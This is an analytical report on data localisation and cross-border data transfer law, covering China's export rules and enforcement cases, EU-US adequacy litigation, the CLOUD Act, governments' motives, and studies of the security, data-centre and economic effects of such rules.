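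Since 20 August 2026, companies that handle important data have also had to follow detailed rules on risk assessment, whether or not they export any. They must assess the risks every year, and again if the security of the data changes significantly. They must file a report with their regulator within 20 working days of finishing the annual assessment. Companies with only ordinary data are encouraged to do an assessment every three years. The assessment also covers AI risks, such as a model memorising personal information from its training data and later revealing it. In serious cases, a company that fails to carry out the assessment faces a fine of up to RMB 10 million and may have to suspend the business concerned.

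These rules became milder between the draft and the final version. Geopolitechs' *China's Final Data Security Risk Assessment Rules* finds that the CAC doubled the time for filing and dropped a compulsory report template. Regulators can now choose whether to require an outside assessor in high-risk cases, which the draft obliged them to do. But the industry ministry and the police ministry have joined the CAC in issuing the rules, and the agencies will coordinate their inspections.

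### Negative lists

The March 2024 rules also allow free-trade zones to draw up negative lists, which name the data that still needs an export procedure. Companies in the zone can send other data abroad without that procedure. Beijing, Shanghai, Hainan and Chongqing are among the places that have issued such lists.

Shanghai published a new version of its data export list on 24 April 2026 and opened the scheme to companies registered anywhere in the city, which no other Chinese city had done. The list contains 109 data items in 29 groups and covers reinsurance, international shipping, meteorology and commercial trade, which includes shops, restaurants and hotels. A company whose data is not on the list may be able to skip the security assessment or standard contract that it would otherwise need.

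A list can also raise the national thresholds. Under an earlier Shanghai list, published by the Fujian Department of Commerce, reinsurers needed an assessment for ordinary personal data only if the data covered at least 10 million people, compared with 1 million nationally. Beijing's list for the car industry keeps the national threshold.

However, only companies in the sectors that the list covers may freely export data that is not on it. The earlier Shanghai version left all other sectors under the national rules and excluded operators of critical infrastructure altogether. If the new version works the same way, a hotel chain in Shanghai can benefit from it but a carmaker cannot. A company therefore has to check that its sector is covered before checking its data against the 109 items.

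### The Ctrip fine

For several years companies had little reason to fear punishment for breaking the export rules. The first publicly known penalty followed a data breach at the fashion brand Dior in May 2025. Investigators found that Dior's Shanghai company had sent customers' data to its headquarters in France without using any of the three routes. It had also failed to inform customers adequately, obtain their separate consent or encrypt the data.

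In January 2026 the Shanghai branch of the CAC publicised two more cases. A hotel company had applied for an assessment of the data it sent abroad for online bookings. The CAC approved the transfer in general but rejected certain fields as unnecessary. The company sent them anyway, and the regulator fined it an undisclosed amount. A property management company had exported details of users' stays and financial accounts without going through any export procedure, and received only a warning. Luo (2026), in *China intensifies its enforcement of data protection*, infers that regulators may regard defying a refusal as worse than never having applied, which is plausible but based on only two cases.

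On 13 June 2026 the same regulator announced that it had fined the online travel agency Ctrip RMB 10 million, or about US$1.5 million. This is the largest known fine for breaking the export rules, according to China Briefing's *Lessons From the RMB 10 Million Ctrip PIPL Fine* (2026). The regulator fined Ctrip for not carrying out the requirements of the security assessment and for exporting personal data illegally, according to National Business Daily's *上海网信办：依法严肃查处违法出境个人信息问题* (2026). The announcement did not describe the data, say how many people were affected or name the recipients.

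Lawyers and consultants interpret the case differently. Luo infers that Ctrip had an approval and exceeded it. China Briefing presumes that Ctrip skipped the assessment, submitted it incorrectly or used a procedure meant for smaller exports. The regulator's wording fits both accounts. Luo's should worry companies that have already passed an assessment, while China Briefing's should worry those that rely on a standard contract.

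The RMB 10 million fine shows that the regulator classified the violation as serious. For ordinary violations, the PIPL allows a fine of at most RMB 1 million, and only if the company refuses to correct them. For serious violations, the limit is RMB 50 million or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

The fine was still small for Ctrip. In a separate case in July 2026, China's market regulator imposed fines and confiscations of RMB 5.179 billion on the group for abusing its dominant position, according to TechNode's *Ctrip hit with $760 million antitrust fine over market dominance abuse* (2026). That was more than 500 times as much. Ctrip's data fine is also not a record for data violations in general, since the CAC fined the ride-hailing company DiDi RMB 8 billion in 2022.

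### Easing or discretion?

The CAC approved more than 90% of the data exports it assessed in 2024, Chik reported in *China approved more than 90 per cent of overseas data transfers*. Wang Qi, a CAC official, said most of the failed applications lacked the consent that the law requires. Only a few failed because exporting important data was not necessary enough or posed a security risk.

There seems to be no comparable national rate for 2025, but in April of that year the CAC published separate figures for important data. It had completed 298 assessments by March 2025. Of these, 44 involved important data, and the CAC rejected seven of those 44 (16%). The 44 applications contained 509 items of important data, and the CAC cleared 325 of them (64%). An approval can therefore cover much less than the company asked for, as the hotel company found with its booking data. The figures leave out companies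 that never applied because they expected a refusal or found it simpler to keep their data in China.

There is good evidence that China has been making data exports easier. Since 2024 the CAC has raised the main threshold for assessments tenfold, exempted routine bookings and payments, and allowed cities to exempt more data through negative lists. In finance, regulators have identified 47 common situations in which banks and other institutions may need no export procedure. Guidelines issued for the car industry in 2026 add exemptions suited to its business, according to Mondaq's *China's 2026 Automotive Data Cross-Border Transfer Guidelines*.

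None of this has reduced the state's power to refuse. The PIPL lets the CAC set the volume thresholds, so the CAC could lower them again without new legislation. Regulators can designate data as important at any time, and a company already exporting it lawfully then has two months to apply for permission. The financial guidelines were sent to the institutions concerned but had not been published when Conventus Law described them. Companies also have reason to think that regulators can use data enforcement for other purposes. The investigation of DiDi reportedly began after the company ignored official warnings to delay its stock market listing, according to DigiChina's *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe 'Despicable' Data Abuses* (2022).

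Chinese officials present easing and control as goals to pursue together. The slogan for Beijing's latest reform plan, in the Beijing municipal government's *《关于进一步深化数据跨境流动便利化综合配套改革实施方案》政策解读*, translates roughly as "free it up and manage it well". In practice, how clear and predictable the rules are depends mainly on the kind of data. A retailer with half a million customers and no sensitive data can look up the right procedure in a table and expect it to stay the same from month to month. A satellite company has much less guidance. China completed its first security assessment for exporting satellite remote-sensing data only in May 2026, according to CGTN's *China completes first remote sensing data export security review* (2026). Such exports had been held up for years by overlapping rules and the difficulty of judging how sensitive the images were.

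## Why do governments want data kept at home?

Governments usually say that localisation laws and transfer restrictions protect people from foreign surveillance, give police and regulators access to evidence, keep useful data from adversaries, or develop the local economy. Critics often suspect that political control is another aim. Many laws have several aims. In 2018 the committee that drafted India's first privacy bill, led by the retired judge B. N. Srikrishna, argued that local copies would help law enforcement, make India less dependent on undersea cables, support an Indian AI industry and hinder foreign spying.

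### Foreign surveillance

The EU has worked out this argument in the most detail. Its Charter of Fundamental Rights makes data protection a right, which would mean little if companies could escape it by moving their files outside the EU. The GDPR therefore allows exports of personal data by three routes, listed in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice invalidates Decision 2016/1250* (2020). The European Commission can declare that a country protects data adequately, which lets companies send data there freely. Without such a decision, a company needs safeguards, usually a standard contract written by the Commission, and the people concerned must have enforceable rights. If neither route is available, exceptions cover particular situations, such as booking a hotel abroad.

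The European Commission has approved transfers to the United States three times, and the EU's Court of Justice has struck down two of those decisions. Both cases began with Max Schrems, an Austrian Facebook user who complained that Facebook's Irish company was sending his data to American servers. After Snowden's disclosures, he argued that American law did not protect his data from the intelligence agencies. The Irish regulator rejected the complaint because the Commission had already approved Safe Harbour, a set of voluntary privacy principles for American companies.

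The Court of Justice of the European Union annulled the Commission's approval of the US Safe Harbour principles in October 2015. The principles bound companies but not the American authorities, and companies had to ignore them whenever they conflicted with national security requirements (*The Court of Justice declares that the Commission's US Safe Harbour Decision*, 2015). The Court held that giving authorities general access to the content of communications compromised the essence of the right to private life. Europeans also had no legal means of seeing or correcting the data the authorities held about them.

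The Court struck down the replacement, Privacy Shield, in July 2020 for similar reasons. It found that the American surveillance programmes were not limited to what was strictly necessary and that Europeans could not enforce their rights against the authorities in court. The ombudsperson who was supposed to deal with complaints was not independent enough and could not bind the intelligence services. The Court upheld standard contracts, but a contract between two companies cannot bind a foreign spy agency, so companies must stop sending data if they cannot keep to the contract. If they carry on, the national regulator has to stop them.

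The present arrangement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, rests on President Biden's October 2022 order, which limited surveillance and led to the creation of a Data Protection Review Court to hear Europeans' complaints. The Commission approved the framework in July 2023. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul that decision, but lost in September 2025. Pingen and Wahl (2025), in *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection*, report that the judges accepted the review court as independent, even though the executive created it and the attorney general appoints its members. The judges also held that bulk collection needs no prior approval if a court can review it afterwards.

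Latombe has appealed to the Court of Justice. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025), he disputes both findings and objects that the president can secretly change the purposes for which the agencies may collect data in bulk. Privacy groups object that a president can revoke the order behind the framework at any time.

A second threat to the framework came in June 2026, when the US Supreme Court, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, upheld the president's removal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC enforces the privacy promises that companies make under the framework. The privacy group noyb, of which Schrems is honorary chair, counts 259 references to the FTC in the Commission's decision in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*. The Charter requires an independent authority to oversee data protection, and Schrems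 argues that the United States no longer has one.

In *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, Duball (2026) reports that officials on both sides disagree with Schrems. Alex Greenstein of the US Commerce Department said the FTC could still enforce the promises, and that complaints reach it only after several other steps have failed. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said the ruling mainly affected the commercial side of the framework and left standard contracts untouched. That commercial focus sets the dispute apart from the earlier judgments, which were about surveillance, but it doesn't answer Schrems's objection, because the Charter requires independent oversight of commercial data too. By 19 November 2026 the Court of Justice had not ruled on Latombe's appeal, and Schrems was still preparing a new complaint. More than 3,700 organisations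 were relying on the framework.

The best objection to the European position is that it applies a double standard. EU law largely leaves national security to the member states, and some of them intercept communications in bulk. The European Court of Human Rights accepted bulk interception in principle in 2021, though it required safeguards, including independent approval at the outset. Defenders of the EU's rules can reply that people have some control over their own government, through elections and the courts, which they do not have over a foreign one.

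### When a foreign company runs the server

American authorities can still demand data kept in Europe if an American company holds it, because the CLOUD Act requires a provider to produce data it controls wherever it is stored. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) argues that the act merely restored an old principle after one court had departed from it. Investigators who want the content of messages must persuade an independent judge that there is probable cause to expect evidence of a specific crime. The company must also fall under American jurisdiction, which the act did not extend.

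Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, made much the same defence under oath in May 2026, before a parliamentary inquiry chaired by Latombe. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026), she added that Microsoft had never disclosed a French public-sector customer's data to a foreign authority. These assurances carry some weight, but the safeguards she described apply to criminal investigations, whereas the Schrems judgments concerned intelligence programmes in which no judge approved each foreign target.

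For its most sensitive data, France looks at who owns and runs the service. A Google executive told the same inquiry that the state's security certification, SecNumCloud, excludes Google by design because the company is American. Google therefore supplies technology to S3NS, a cloud company controlled by the French defence group Thales, where Google has an observer's seat but no vote or veto. Microsoft supplies Bleu, a company set up by Orange and Capgemini, whose cloud is physically disconnected from Microsoft's public cloud. These arrangements make it much harder for an American court to obtain the data, although the French companies still depend on American software.

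### Evidence for police and regulators

Suppose detectives in Delhi are investigating a murder. The victim and the suspect, both Indian, wrote to each other through an American e-mail service. The company may refuse to hand over the messages because American law restricts disclosure to foreign governments. The police then have to use a mutual legal assistance treaty. India sends a request to the United States, where officials review it under American standards and may ask a judge for an order. If the judge agrees, the American government obtains the messages and sends them to India.

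This can take many months, and the U.S. Department of Justice concedes that the system has struggled to keep up with demand. The department also says that American warrant requirements are perhaps the toughest in the world, which is one reason foreign police find the process so demanding. To the Indian government, it looks as if an American judge can block an Indian murder inquiry merely because the e-mail company is based in the United States. If a copy of the data were kept on an Indian server, the police could search it under Indian law.

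The United States replies that police need power over the company, wherever the data is stored. Large providers split files into pieces and move them between countries, so even the provider may not know where a message is at a given moment. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime requires its more than 60 members to have laws that can make companies in their territory hand over data they control, with no exception for data held abroad. The EU adopted a similar rule for its own investigators in 2023.

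The power to demand data that a company stores abroad does not help if another country's law forbids the company to comply. The CLOUD Act therefore lets the United States make agreements under which each side removes its legal barriers to the other's orders. Police in the partner country can then send orders directly to American providers. These orders must concern serious crime, target specific people or accounts and be open to independent review. They may not target Americans or be used to restrict free speech. Britain and Australia have signed such agreements. Governments that cannot meet the conditions still depend on the slow process of requesting data under legal assistance treaties, so local storage still appeals to them. It does not let their police read end-to-end encrypted messages, though, because the server holds no readable copy.

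Regulators have a stronger claim to quick access, because they inspect firms continuously and cannot wait months for each file. The Reserve Bank of India justified its payments rule by the need for "unfettered supervisory access". An access rule like Denmark's could in principle meet that need without restricting where data is stored. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada takes this approach to finance, forbidding localisation as long as regulators have immediate and continuing access. But a promise of access is least reliable when a bank is collapsing or two governments are in dispute. American financial regulators made this argument, citing the 2008 crisis, to have finance excluded from the ban on localisation in an earlier Pacific trade deal.

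### What could an adversary do with the data?

American and Chinese officials both worry about what bulk data can reveal when combined. A foreign agency can learn almost nothing from one taxi ride, but a year of rides can show where an official lives and which ministry is working through the night. In 2015 the ride-hailing company DiDi and the state news agency Xinhua published an analysis of trips to and from Beijing ministries, showing which ministries worked late. It was meant as light news, but it illustrates why China later treated such data as a security matter.

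According to the presidential order behind the US Justice Department's 2025 rule on sensitive data, hostile governments can use AI to search large datasets for ways to track soldiers and officials, blackmail people and intimidate dissidents. The US concern is mostly about personal information, and the rule names six countries. China's controls apply equally to all foreign destinations and also cover data that isn't about individuals. For example, its 2021 rules for the car industry classify data on traffic around military sites as important data. That same year, the Chinese military reportedly barred Teslas, which carry cameras, from its premises. In January 2025 the United States announced a ban on Chinese software in connected cars.

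The US government has also rejected local storage as a solution when the company is Chinese. TikTok offered to keep American users' data on US servers run by Oracle, an American company. The government thought this inadequate while TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, kept control, because Chinese law requires companies to assist the intelligence services. French politicians have much the same worry about Microsoft. Congress ordered a sale or a ban in 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025.

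An adversary can also steal data that never leaves the country. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had taken background-check records on more than 21 million people from a federal agency. A transfer restriction would not have stopped them. Supporters of restrictions can reply that theft is risky and ends once discovered, while a company that buys data legally can get an update every month. This is a fair defence of a narrow rule about sales to named countries, but a weaker defence of China's broad category of important data, under which a company may learn only later that its data was sensitive.

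### Raw data and finished services

Supporters of localisation in poorer countries think data is now traded much as cotton was when colonies exported it and bought back cloth. People in Lagos or Mumbai produce data by using their phones, foreign companies turn it into advertising systems and AI models, and the same people then pay for the results. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, warned in its 2019 *Digital Economy Report* that developing countries could become mere providers of raw data while paying for the "digital intelligence" that others produced from it. Companies in the United States and China accounted for 90% of the market value of the 70 largest digital platforms, and those in Africa and Latin America together for about 1%.

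The scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias popularised the term "data colonialism" to describe how companies take data from people's lives for profit. In India, Mukesh Ambani, chairman of the conglomerate Reliance, called in 2019 for a movement against "data colonisation" and compared it to Gandhi's campaign against British rule. The Ethiopian-born researcher Abeba Birhane has criticised the "algorithmic colonization" of Africa by imported systems that reflect Western values and interests. A 2021 South African draft policy would make data generated in the country South Africa's property.

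The comparison with older forms of extraction has limits. In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) compare AI with oil in the twentieth-century Middle East, where foreign companies acquired exclusive rights over whole territories. They point out that oil has to be extracted where it lies, while companies present AI as something any country can develop. Data also differs from oil and cotton because it can be copied abroad while the original stays at home. A Kenyan start-up can still use Kenyan data after Google has used it, if the start-up can get access to it.

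The main objection is that storing data in a country doesn't give local companies access to it. They also need engineers, reliable electricity, capital and customers. A storage rule may simply send money to whoever owns the data centres. Ambani's own company stood to gain from restrictions on foreign rivals, and a year after his speech it sold stakes in its digital business to Facebook and Google. In 2021 Senegal announced that it would move government data to a new national data centre in the name of digital sovereignty. The centre was built with Chinese finance and Huawei equipment.

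Advocates can reply that no country builds such an industry without some protection at the start, and that control over data gives a poor country something to bargain with. They often point to China, whose internet companies were protected from foreign competition as they grew. But China also had an enormous home market and blocked many foreign services outright, so its success is weak evidence for the effect of storage rules alone. UNCTAD's own position was more moderate than that of some of its readers, and seems more defensible. In its 2021 report, it argued that neither strict localisation nor entirely free data flows were likely to serve development, and it stressed countries' capacity to process data.

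### Political control

Few governments describe censorship as the purpose of a localisation law. They say that a company with millions of users in a country should obey that country's laws, as its newspapers do, and that executives in California should not decide what is lawful in Vietnam. Democracies accept part of this argument. Germany, for example, requires platforms to remove Nazi propaganda that would be legal in the United States. The disagreement is over what the laws forbid and whether an independent court can stop officials who go too far.

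Local storage helps a government because officials can seize or switch off servers inside the country. Reuters reported in 2020 that state-owned telecoms companies in Vietnam had taken Facebook's local servers offline for about seven weeks, until Facebook agreed to remove many more "anti-state" posts. Local storage also makes it easier for officials to obtain data. In 2018 Apple moved its Chinese customers' iCloud accounts to a state-owned company in Guizhou and began keeping the encryption keys in China. Chinese authorities had previously needed to go through the American legal system to get that data, but could now go through China's.

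Local staff may give a government even more leverage over a company than local servers do. In 2021 Apple and Google removed a voting app made by allies of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, after officials threatened to prosecute the companies' employees in Russia. Vietnam's 2018 law and Russia's rules for foreign hosting firms both require a local office, which would hardly be needed just to protect privacy. Jiang and Belli, quoted by Yew and colleagues, warn that projects in the name of digital sovereignty may often "disguise ambitions to intensify control through digital means".

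### Reading motives from the text of a law

Official explanations are poor evidence of motive, since nearly every government can claim to protect privacy. A law's scope and exemptions are often better evidence.

| Aim | What a law with this aim would look like | What would suggest another aim |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from foreign surveillance | Restricts copies abroad and foreign control of providers | Copies may go anywhere once the original is at home |
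| Evidence | Guarantees access, or requires a local copy | No copies allowed abroad |
| National security | Covers specific sensitive data or hostile countries | Covers everyday business data and friendly countries alike |
| Economic development | Covers commercially valuable data and helps local firms use it | Local firms get no access to the data |
| Political control | Covers social media and messages, requires local staff, exempts state agencies | Covers only accounts or technical records |

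Russia's law does little to protect data from foreign spies, because companies may send copies abroad once they have recorded the data in Russia. It makes more sense as a way to give Russian authorities access. Vietnam requires foreign companies to store data locally as a penalty for not cooperating, which strongly suggests that it wants leverage over them. The Reserve Bank of India needed a complete local copy to supervise payments, but it also told companies to delete most copies abroad. Supervision does not explain the deletion requirement, though a wish to keep the data from foreign governments or to help Indian processors might.

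India's 2023 privacy act lets the government exempt its own agencies, which weakens any claim that the act protects citizens from surveillance in general. But European privacy law also has exemptions for national security, so having one does not prove that a government wants political control. How broad the exemption is and who can review its use matter more than whether it exists.

A law may also have several motives because several groups supported it. Sarkar (2026), in *Searching for European Alternatives*, examined 22 decisions by European public bodies to move away from dominant software. Before 2020 the bodies mostly cited cost or dependence on one supplier, and afterwards they mostly cited digital sovereignty. Several of the later decisions also mentioned investment in local industry, and Copenhagen and Aarhus cited costs and uncertainty about the American administration. Sarkar selected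 notable cases, so the numbers do not represent Europe as a whole, but they suggest that fear of foreign power and support for local firms often go together.

China's export rules show a similar mixture. The imagined travel company in Shanghai could send 2 million passport numbers abroad for bookings without review, but would need a review to send 1.2 million e-mail addresses for marketing. The passport numbers would surely be more useful to a foreign intelligence agency. The exemption for bookings makes sense only if the government also wants international travel and trade to continue, and accepts some security risk in return.

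## Do the laws make data safer, and what do they cost?

There is no good evidence that data localisation laws make data safer, and there is some reason to think the strictest laws make it harder to defend. Their cost depends mainly on whether they allow copies to leave the country. The most detailed economic model suggests that requiring a copy to be kept in the country costs very little, while banning data exports across the whole economy would seriously damage it. Most of the research is recent, and several of the best-known figures rest on small samples or strong assumptions.

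### Attacks in countries with and without the laws

Governments often justify localisation by arguing that data is more secure at home. William Akoto, Samantha Bradshaw and Trey Herr tested this in a study that came out in August 2026. According to *Do data localization policies really improve cybersecurity outcomes?*, a summary from American University, where they work, they compiled a dataset of localisation laws and compared cyberattacks in countries with and without them. Their data covers 195 countries from 2000 to 2022. They found that the laws had no statistically significant effect on data theft, disruption of services or hijacking of computer systems.

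The researchers could not tell the effect apart from zero, so the laws may still do modest good or harm. American University overstates the result by describing countries that enforce localisation as "just as vulnerable" as the rest.

The study also has less data than its scope suggests. It covers 195 countries over 23 years, which makes 4,485 combinations of country and year, but its statistical models use 1,215 observations. If each observation is one country in one year, almost three-quarters are missing. Such gaps are usually largest for poorer countries, so the finding may not hold for them.

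Another difficulty is that governments don't adopt these laws at random. Suppose a law prevents one attack in ten, but the countries that adopt it faced more attacks to begin with. The two differences could cancel out, making the law look useless. A law could also look more effective than it is, because a government that passes it may be spending more on security at the same time. Finally, an attack enters the statistics only if someone discovers and discloses it, so a country that gives its regulators more access to company data may discover more attacks even if no more occur.

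National figures are also too broad to show the effect of a narrow law. India's rule on payment data, for example, could work perfectly without visibly changing the number of attacks on the country.

Even so, the finding counts against the stronger claims for localisation. If keeping data in the country prevented a large share of attacks, some sign of it would probably have appeared over 23 years. The lack of a clear effect also fits the fact that attackers usually break in over the internet, so they don't need to be near the server.

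### How an export ban could weaken defences

*Risks to Cybersecurity from Data Localization, Organized by Techniques, Tactics, and Procedures* (Swire, Kennedy-Mayo and colleagues, 2023) argues that localisation can help attackers. The paper focuses on export bans, because a rule that only requires a local copy still lets a company send its data to security analysts abroad. Analysts look for intruders in records of who logged in, when, from where and on which device. These records contain usernames and IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on the internet), which EU law often treats as personal data.

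Suppose a hospital group has clinics in two countries, and a doctor's account is logged in to at one clinic and then, ten minutes later, at the other. Anyone who saw both records would suspect a stolen password. But if neither country lets login records leave, each clinic's security team sees only one login, which looks ordinary.

Export bans also hinder penetration testing, in which an organisation hires friendly hackers to look for weaknesses. The testers have to stop wherever their work would move personal data across a border, while criminals ignore the bans. Swire and colleagues reviewed MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, and judged that losing access to personal data would hamper defenders against 13 of its 14 tactics. This was a thought exercise that assumed defenders had no personal data at all, whereas a localisation law leaves the data available to defenders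 inside the country.

In a companion paper, *The Risks to Cybersecurity from Data Localization* (2025), Swire and Kennedy-Mayo add that organisations buy many security services from outside firms, in a global market worth roughly $300 billion a year. A ban on data exports would cut a country's organisations off from some of the best of these firms and make it harder for organisations to warn each other about threats. Privacy regulators have already intervened in this market. In 2021 Portugal's data protection authority ordered a government agency to stop using Cloudflare, an American security company.

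Swire and colleagues also built a small model of how long it takes to detect an attacker. The attacker has a list of 100 million internet addresses and tries one a minute, slowly enough to avoid attention. A security company protects 100,000 of these addresses, or one in 1,000. It detects the attacker the first time the attacker tries a protected address, and can then defend all its customers. The chance that it has detected the attacker after n attempts is very nearly 1 − (1 − 1/1,000)ⁿ, which reaches 80% after about 27 hours. If localisation splits the company's network into two equal halves that share nothing, each half protects only one address in 2,000, and Swire and colleagues calculate that it needs 55 hours to reach 80%.

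They describe this as more than doubling the detection time, although the formula gives about 54 hours, which is almost exactly double. The doubling follows from the set-up, because a defender with half as many sensors waits twice as long for the first hit. The assumption that the two halves share no information is more questionable. Together they still protect 100,000 addresses, so one of them will detect the attacker as early as the undivided company would have. The delay arises only because that half cannot warn the other. If the law let security companies pass on an attacker's address, the delay in this model would almost disappear. Swire and colleagues recommend exceptions for security work, and knew of no general export ban with one for detecting attacks.

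Three of the six authors have a commercial interest in the answer because they work for CrowdStrike, an American company that sells this kind of cloud-based protection. Microsoft supported the research. The authors' reasoning is easy to check and mostly holds up, but it leaves out the risks of relying on a single global provider. In July 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide, by Microsoft's estimate. The argument also lacks evidence from real attacks. If export bans did great harm, countries with localisation laws might be expected to suffer more attacks, but Akoto, Bradshaw and Herr did not find this.

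### Do stricter rules attract data centres?

Governments that want a local data industry, or servers within reach of their own police, need data centres in their country. *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography* (Kässi and Lehdonvirta, 2026) tracks openings in 158 countries from 2010 to 2024 to examine whether companies build more data centres after a country tightens its rules. It covers general restrictions on transferring personal data but not rules for particular sectors, such as banking, so its findings are mostly about soft localisation.

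An AI model read each country's main privacy law and rated it from 0, for no rules on transfers, to 6, for laws that require approval of every transfer. A human reviewer independently rated 20 of the laws and agreed with the model each time. Seventy-one countries counted as strict because they were rated 4, the level of the EU's GDPR, or higher. The ratings are based on the text of the main law, so they can miss exemptions made elsewhere. China, for example, is rated 6 despite its exemptions for small exports.

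Kässi and Lehdonvirta then compared openings before and after each country became strict. They used countries that had not yet tightened their rules, or never did, to estimate what would have happened otherwise. Across all countries, the strict rules were followed by an extra 0.7 data centres a year, but the margin of error was so wide that the true figure could easily be zero. The increase was clearer in "downstream" economies, whose industries are closer to the final consumer and so probably handle more personal data. These gained about 1.3 data centres a year, a third more than before. Larger economies gained about one a year, though this estimate is less certain. Smaller economies, and those whose industries mainly supply other industries, gained almost nothing.

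Some evidence suggests that the laws caused the increase. Openings had not been rising unusually fast in these countries before they tightened their rules, and the estimated increase was larger for stricter laws. The number of new cryptocurrency mining centres, which process no personal data, did not change. A government policy of promoting all kinds of data centres might have increased that number too, although crypto miners choose sites mainly for cheap power and cooling and might have ignored such a policy.

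The statistics are fragile, however. The researchers looked at six groups of countries, which raises the chance that one will show an effect by luck. When they corrected for this, neither the downstream nor the larger economies showed a significant increase. Both did when they also capped the most extreme values, which suggests that a few countries with very large numbers of openings were obscuring the pattern. New electrical capacity in downstream economies rose by 79 megawatts a year, compared with an earlier average of 17. This probably exaggerates the effect, because the database lists each site's current capacity even if the owner added most of it years after opening.

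The GDPR lets data move freely within the EU, so a French company can comply by using a data centre in Ireland and has no legal reason to want one in France. Yet the study classes every EU member state as strict. Kässi and Lehdonvirta found no sign that a country's stricter law raised or lowered data centre construction in neighbouring countries, but this doesn't explain why the GDPR would lead companies to build in one member state rather than another.

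More data centres can also mean higher costs for the companies that use them. Kässi and Lehdonvirta show this with a model in which the law requires companies to do a certain share of their computing at home. If domestic computing is already cheaper, the law changes nothing. Suppose instead that an hour of computing costs €1.00 abroad and €1.20 at home, and that the law requires a company to do half of its computing at home. The average price rises to €1.10, and the company buys less computing in total but more from domestic data centres. If domestic computing is much more expensive, companies may cut back so far that even domestic data centres lose business.

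### Who runs the data centres?

It also matters who runs these centres, because an operator's home government may be able to demand the data. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) uses public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operate 18% of the projects, but these account for 48% of the investment. Chinese companies operate 8% of the projects, with 5% of the investment. Among projects described as being for AI, the American share of investment is 56%.

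The researchers could not identify the operators of 53% of the projects, which account for 36% of the investment. The American share of investment in the sample could therefore be anywhere between 48% and 84%. Among projects with a known operator, it is about three-quarters.

The sample is not representative of all data centres. The researchers began by asking an AI search tool whether each country had "sovereign compute projects", which favours projects that governments have advertised. They also started from a list of well-known cloud companies, so they were less likely to miss Amazon or Microsoft than a small local operator. Chinese projects are probably under-reported. The researchers used investment as a rough measure of computing power, although the same computers can cost more to house in one country than in another. They stopped collecting data in late 2024, so the figures leave out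 the construction boom since then.

Despite these weaknesses, the study shows that many governments could move data to their own countries and still leave it subject to foreign law. The researchers found American operators but no Chinese ones in 26 countries, and Chinese operators but no American ones in eight. The Chinese companies were concentrated in Africa and South Asia, in countries such as Ghana, Senegal and Bangladesh.

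This matters little to police who need evidence from a local server, but much more to a government worried about the CLOUD Act. However, Richardson and colleagues point out that a legal claim does not by itself give a foreign government control of the data. Whether that government gets the data also depends on its power to enforce an order, whether the company cooperates, and any agreements between the two countries.

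### Do people want their data kept at home?

Some governments say that localisation gives people what they want. The economists Jeffrey Prince and Scott Wallsten tested this with 11,375 people in France, India, Italy, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. *People care about whether their data are shared, but not so much* (2025), a post on an economics blog, describes their experiment. Each person answered ten questions about imaginary services, such as a health app or a bank, choosing between ways of handling their data: not sharing it, sharing it only within the country, sharing it internationally, or sharing it internationally except with China and Russia. The economists used these choices to estimate how much people valued each arrangement.

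People in all seven countries disliked having their data shared, but in most cases it mattered little to them whether the data went abroad. They preferred domestic sharing for only a few types of data: bank balances, facial recognition data, home addresses, phone numbers and, in one case, voiceprints. These were also the data they most wanted to keep entirely private. Excluding China and Russia from the countries that could receive the data made no noticeable difference. There was even weak evidence that people in Japan and South Korea preferred to include them. That result is surprising enough to raise doubts about how carefully people read the option.

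The participants came from an online panel and made hypothetical choices, so they may not represent their countries or behave the same way with real services. According to *People care about whether their data are shared, but not so much*, the economists' article does not give the number of options in each question. The experiment also left out China, Russia and Vietnam, whose governments have gone much further in localising data.

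The results weaken the claim that localisation meets strong public demand, at least in these seven countries. They are weaker evidence on national security, because people's answers about their own data are a poor guide to the risks of bulk data.

### What would restrictions cost the world economy?

*Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (OECD/WTO, 2025) gives the most detailed recent estimates. It uses a computable general equilibrium model, a set of equations describing how industries in different countries buy from and sell to each other. The economists change a cost, and the model recalculates prices, production and trade until supply matches demand in every market. They then compare the new total with the old one, using 2017 as the starting point. This gives the difference between two hypothetical economies but does not forecast when the change would happen.

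In the model, data rules change the cost of exporting, the amount of work companies have to give to domestic data services, and how far customers trust companies with their data. To estimate export costs, the economists used the statistical relationship between countries' exports and their scores on an OECD index of barriers to digital trade. Replacing safeguards with case-by-case approval worsens a country's score by 0.04 points. In the model, this raises the cost of exporting by 1.6% for computer equipment but by 23% for some business services. The index covers many barriers besides data rules, so this method assumes that a data rule harms exports as much as any other barrier with the same weight in the index.

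The model covers transfer restrictions separately from localisation laws. The four scenarios it compares for transfer restrictions all leave existing localisation laws in place.

| Scenario for transfer rules | What countries do | World GDP | World exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | All abolish their transfer restrictions | −0.91% | −2.12% |
| Open flows with safeguards | Those with no rules adopt safeguards, and those that approve transfers case by case switch to safeguards | +1.77% | +3.60% |
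| Rival blocs | Western and Eastern blocs, defined by votes at the UN, require case-by-case approval for transfers to each other | −0.94% | −1.76% |
| Full restriction | All require case-by-case approval for transfers to every other country | −4.53% | −8.45% |

Safeguards here are conditions that companies can meet in advance, such as signing a standard contract. Low-income economies would gain the most from the second scenario, because many of them now have either no rules or very strict ones. Their GDP would rise by about 5%, compared with 0.5% in high-income economies.

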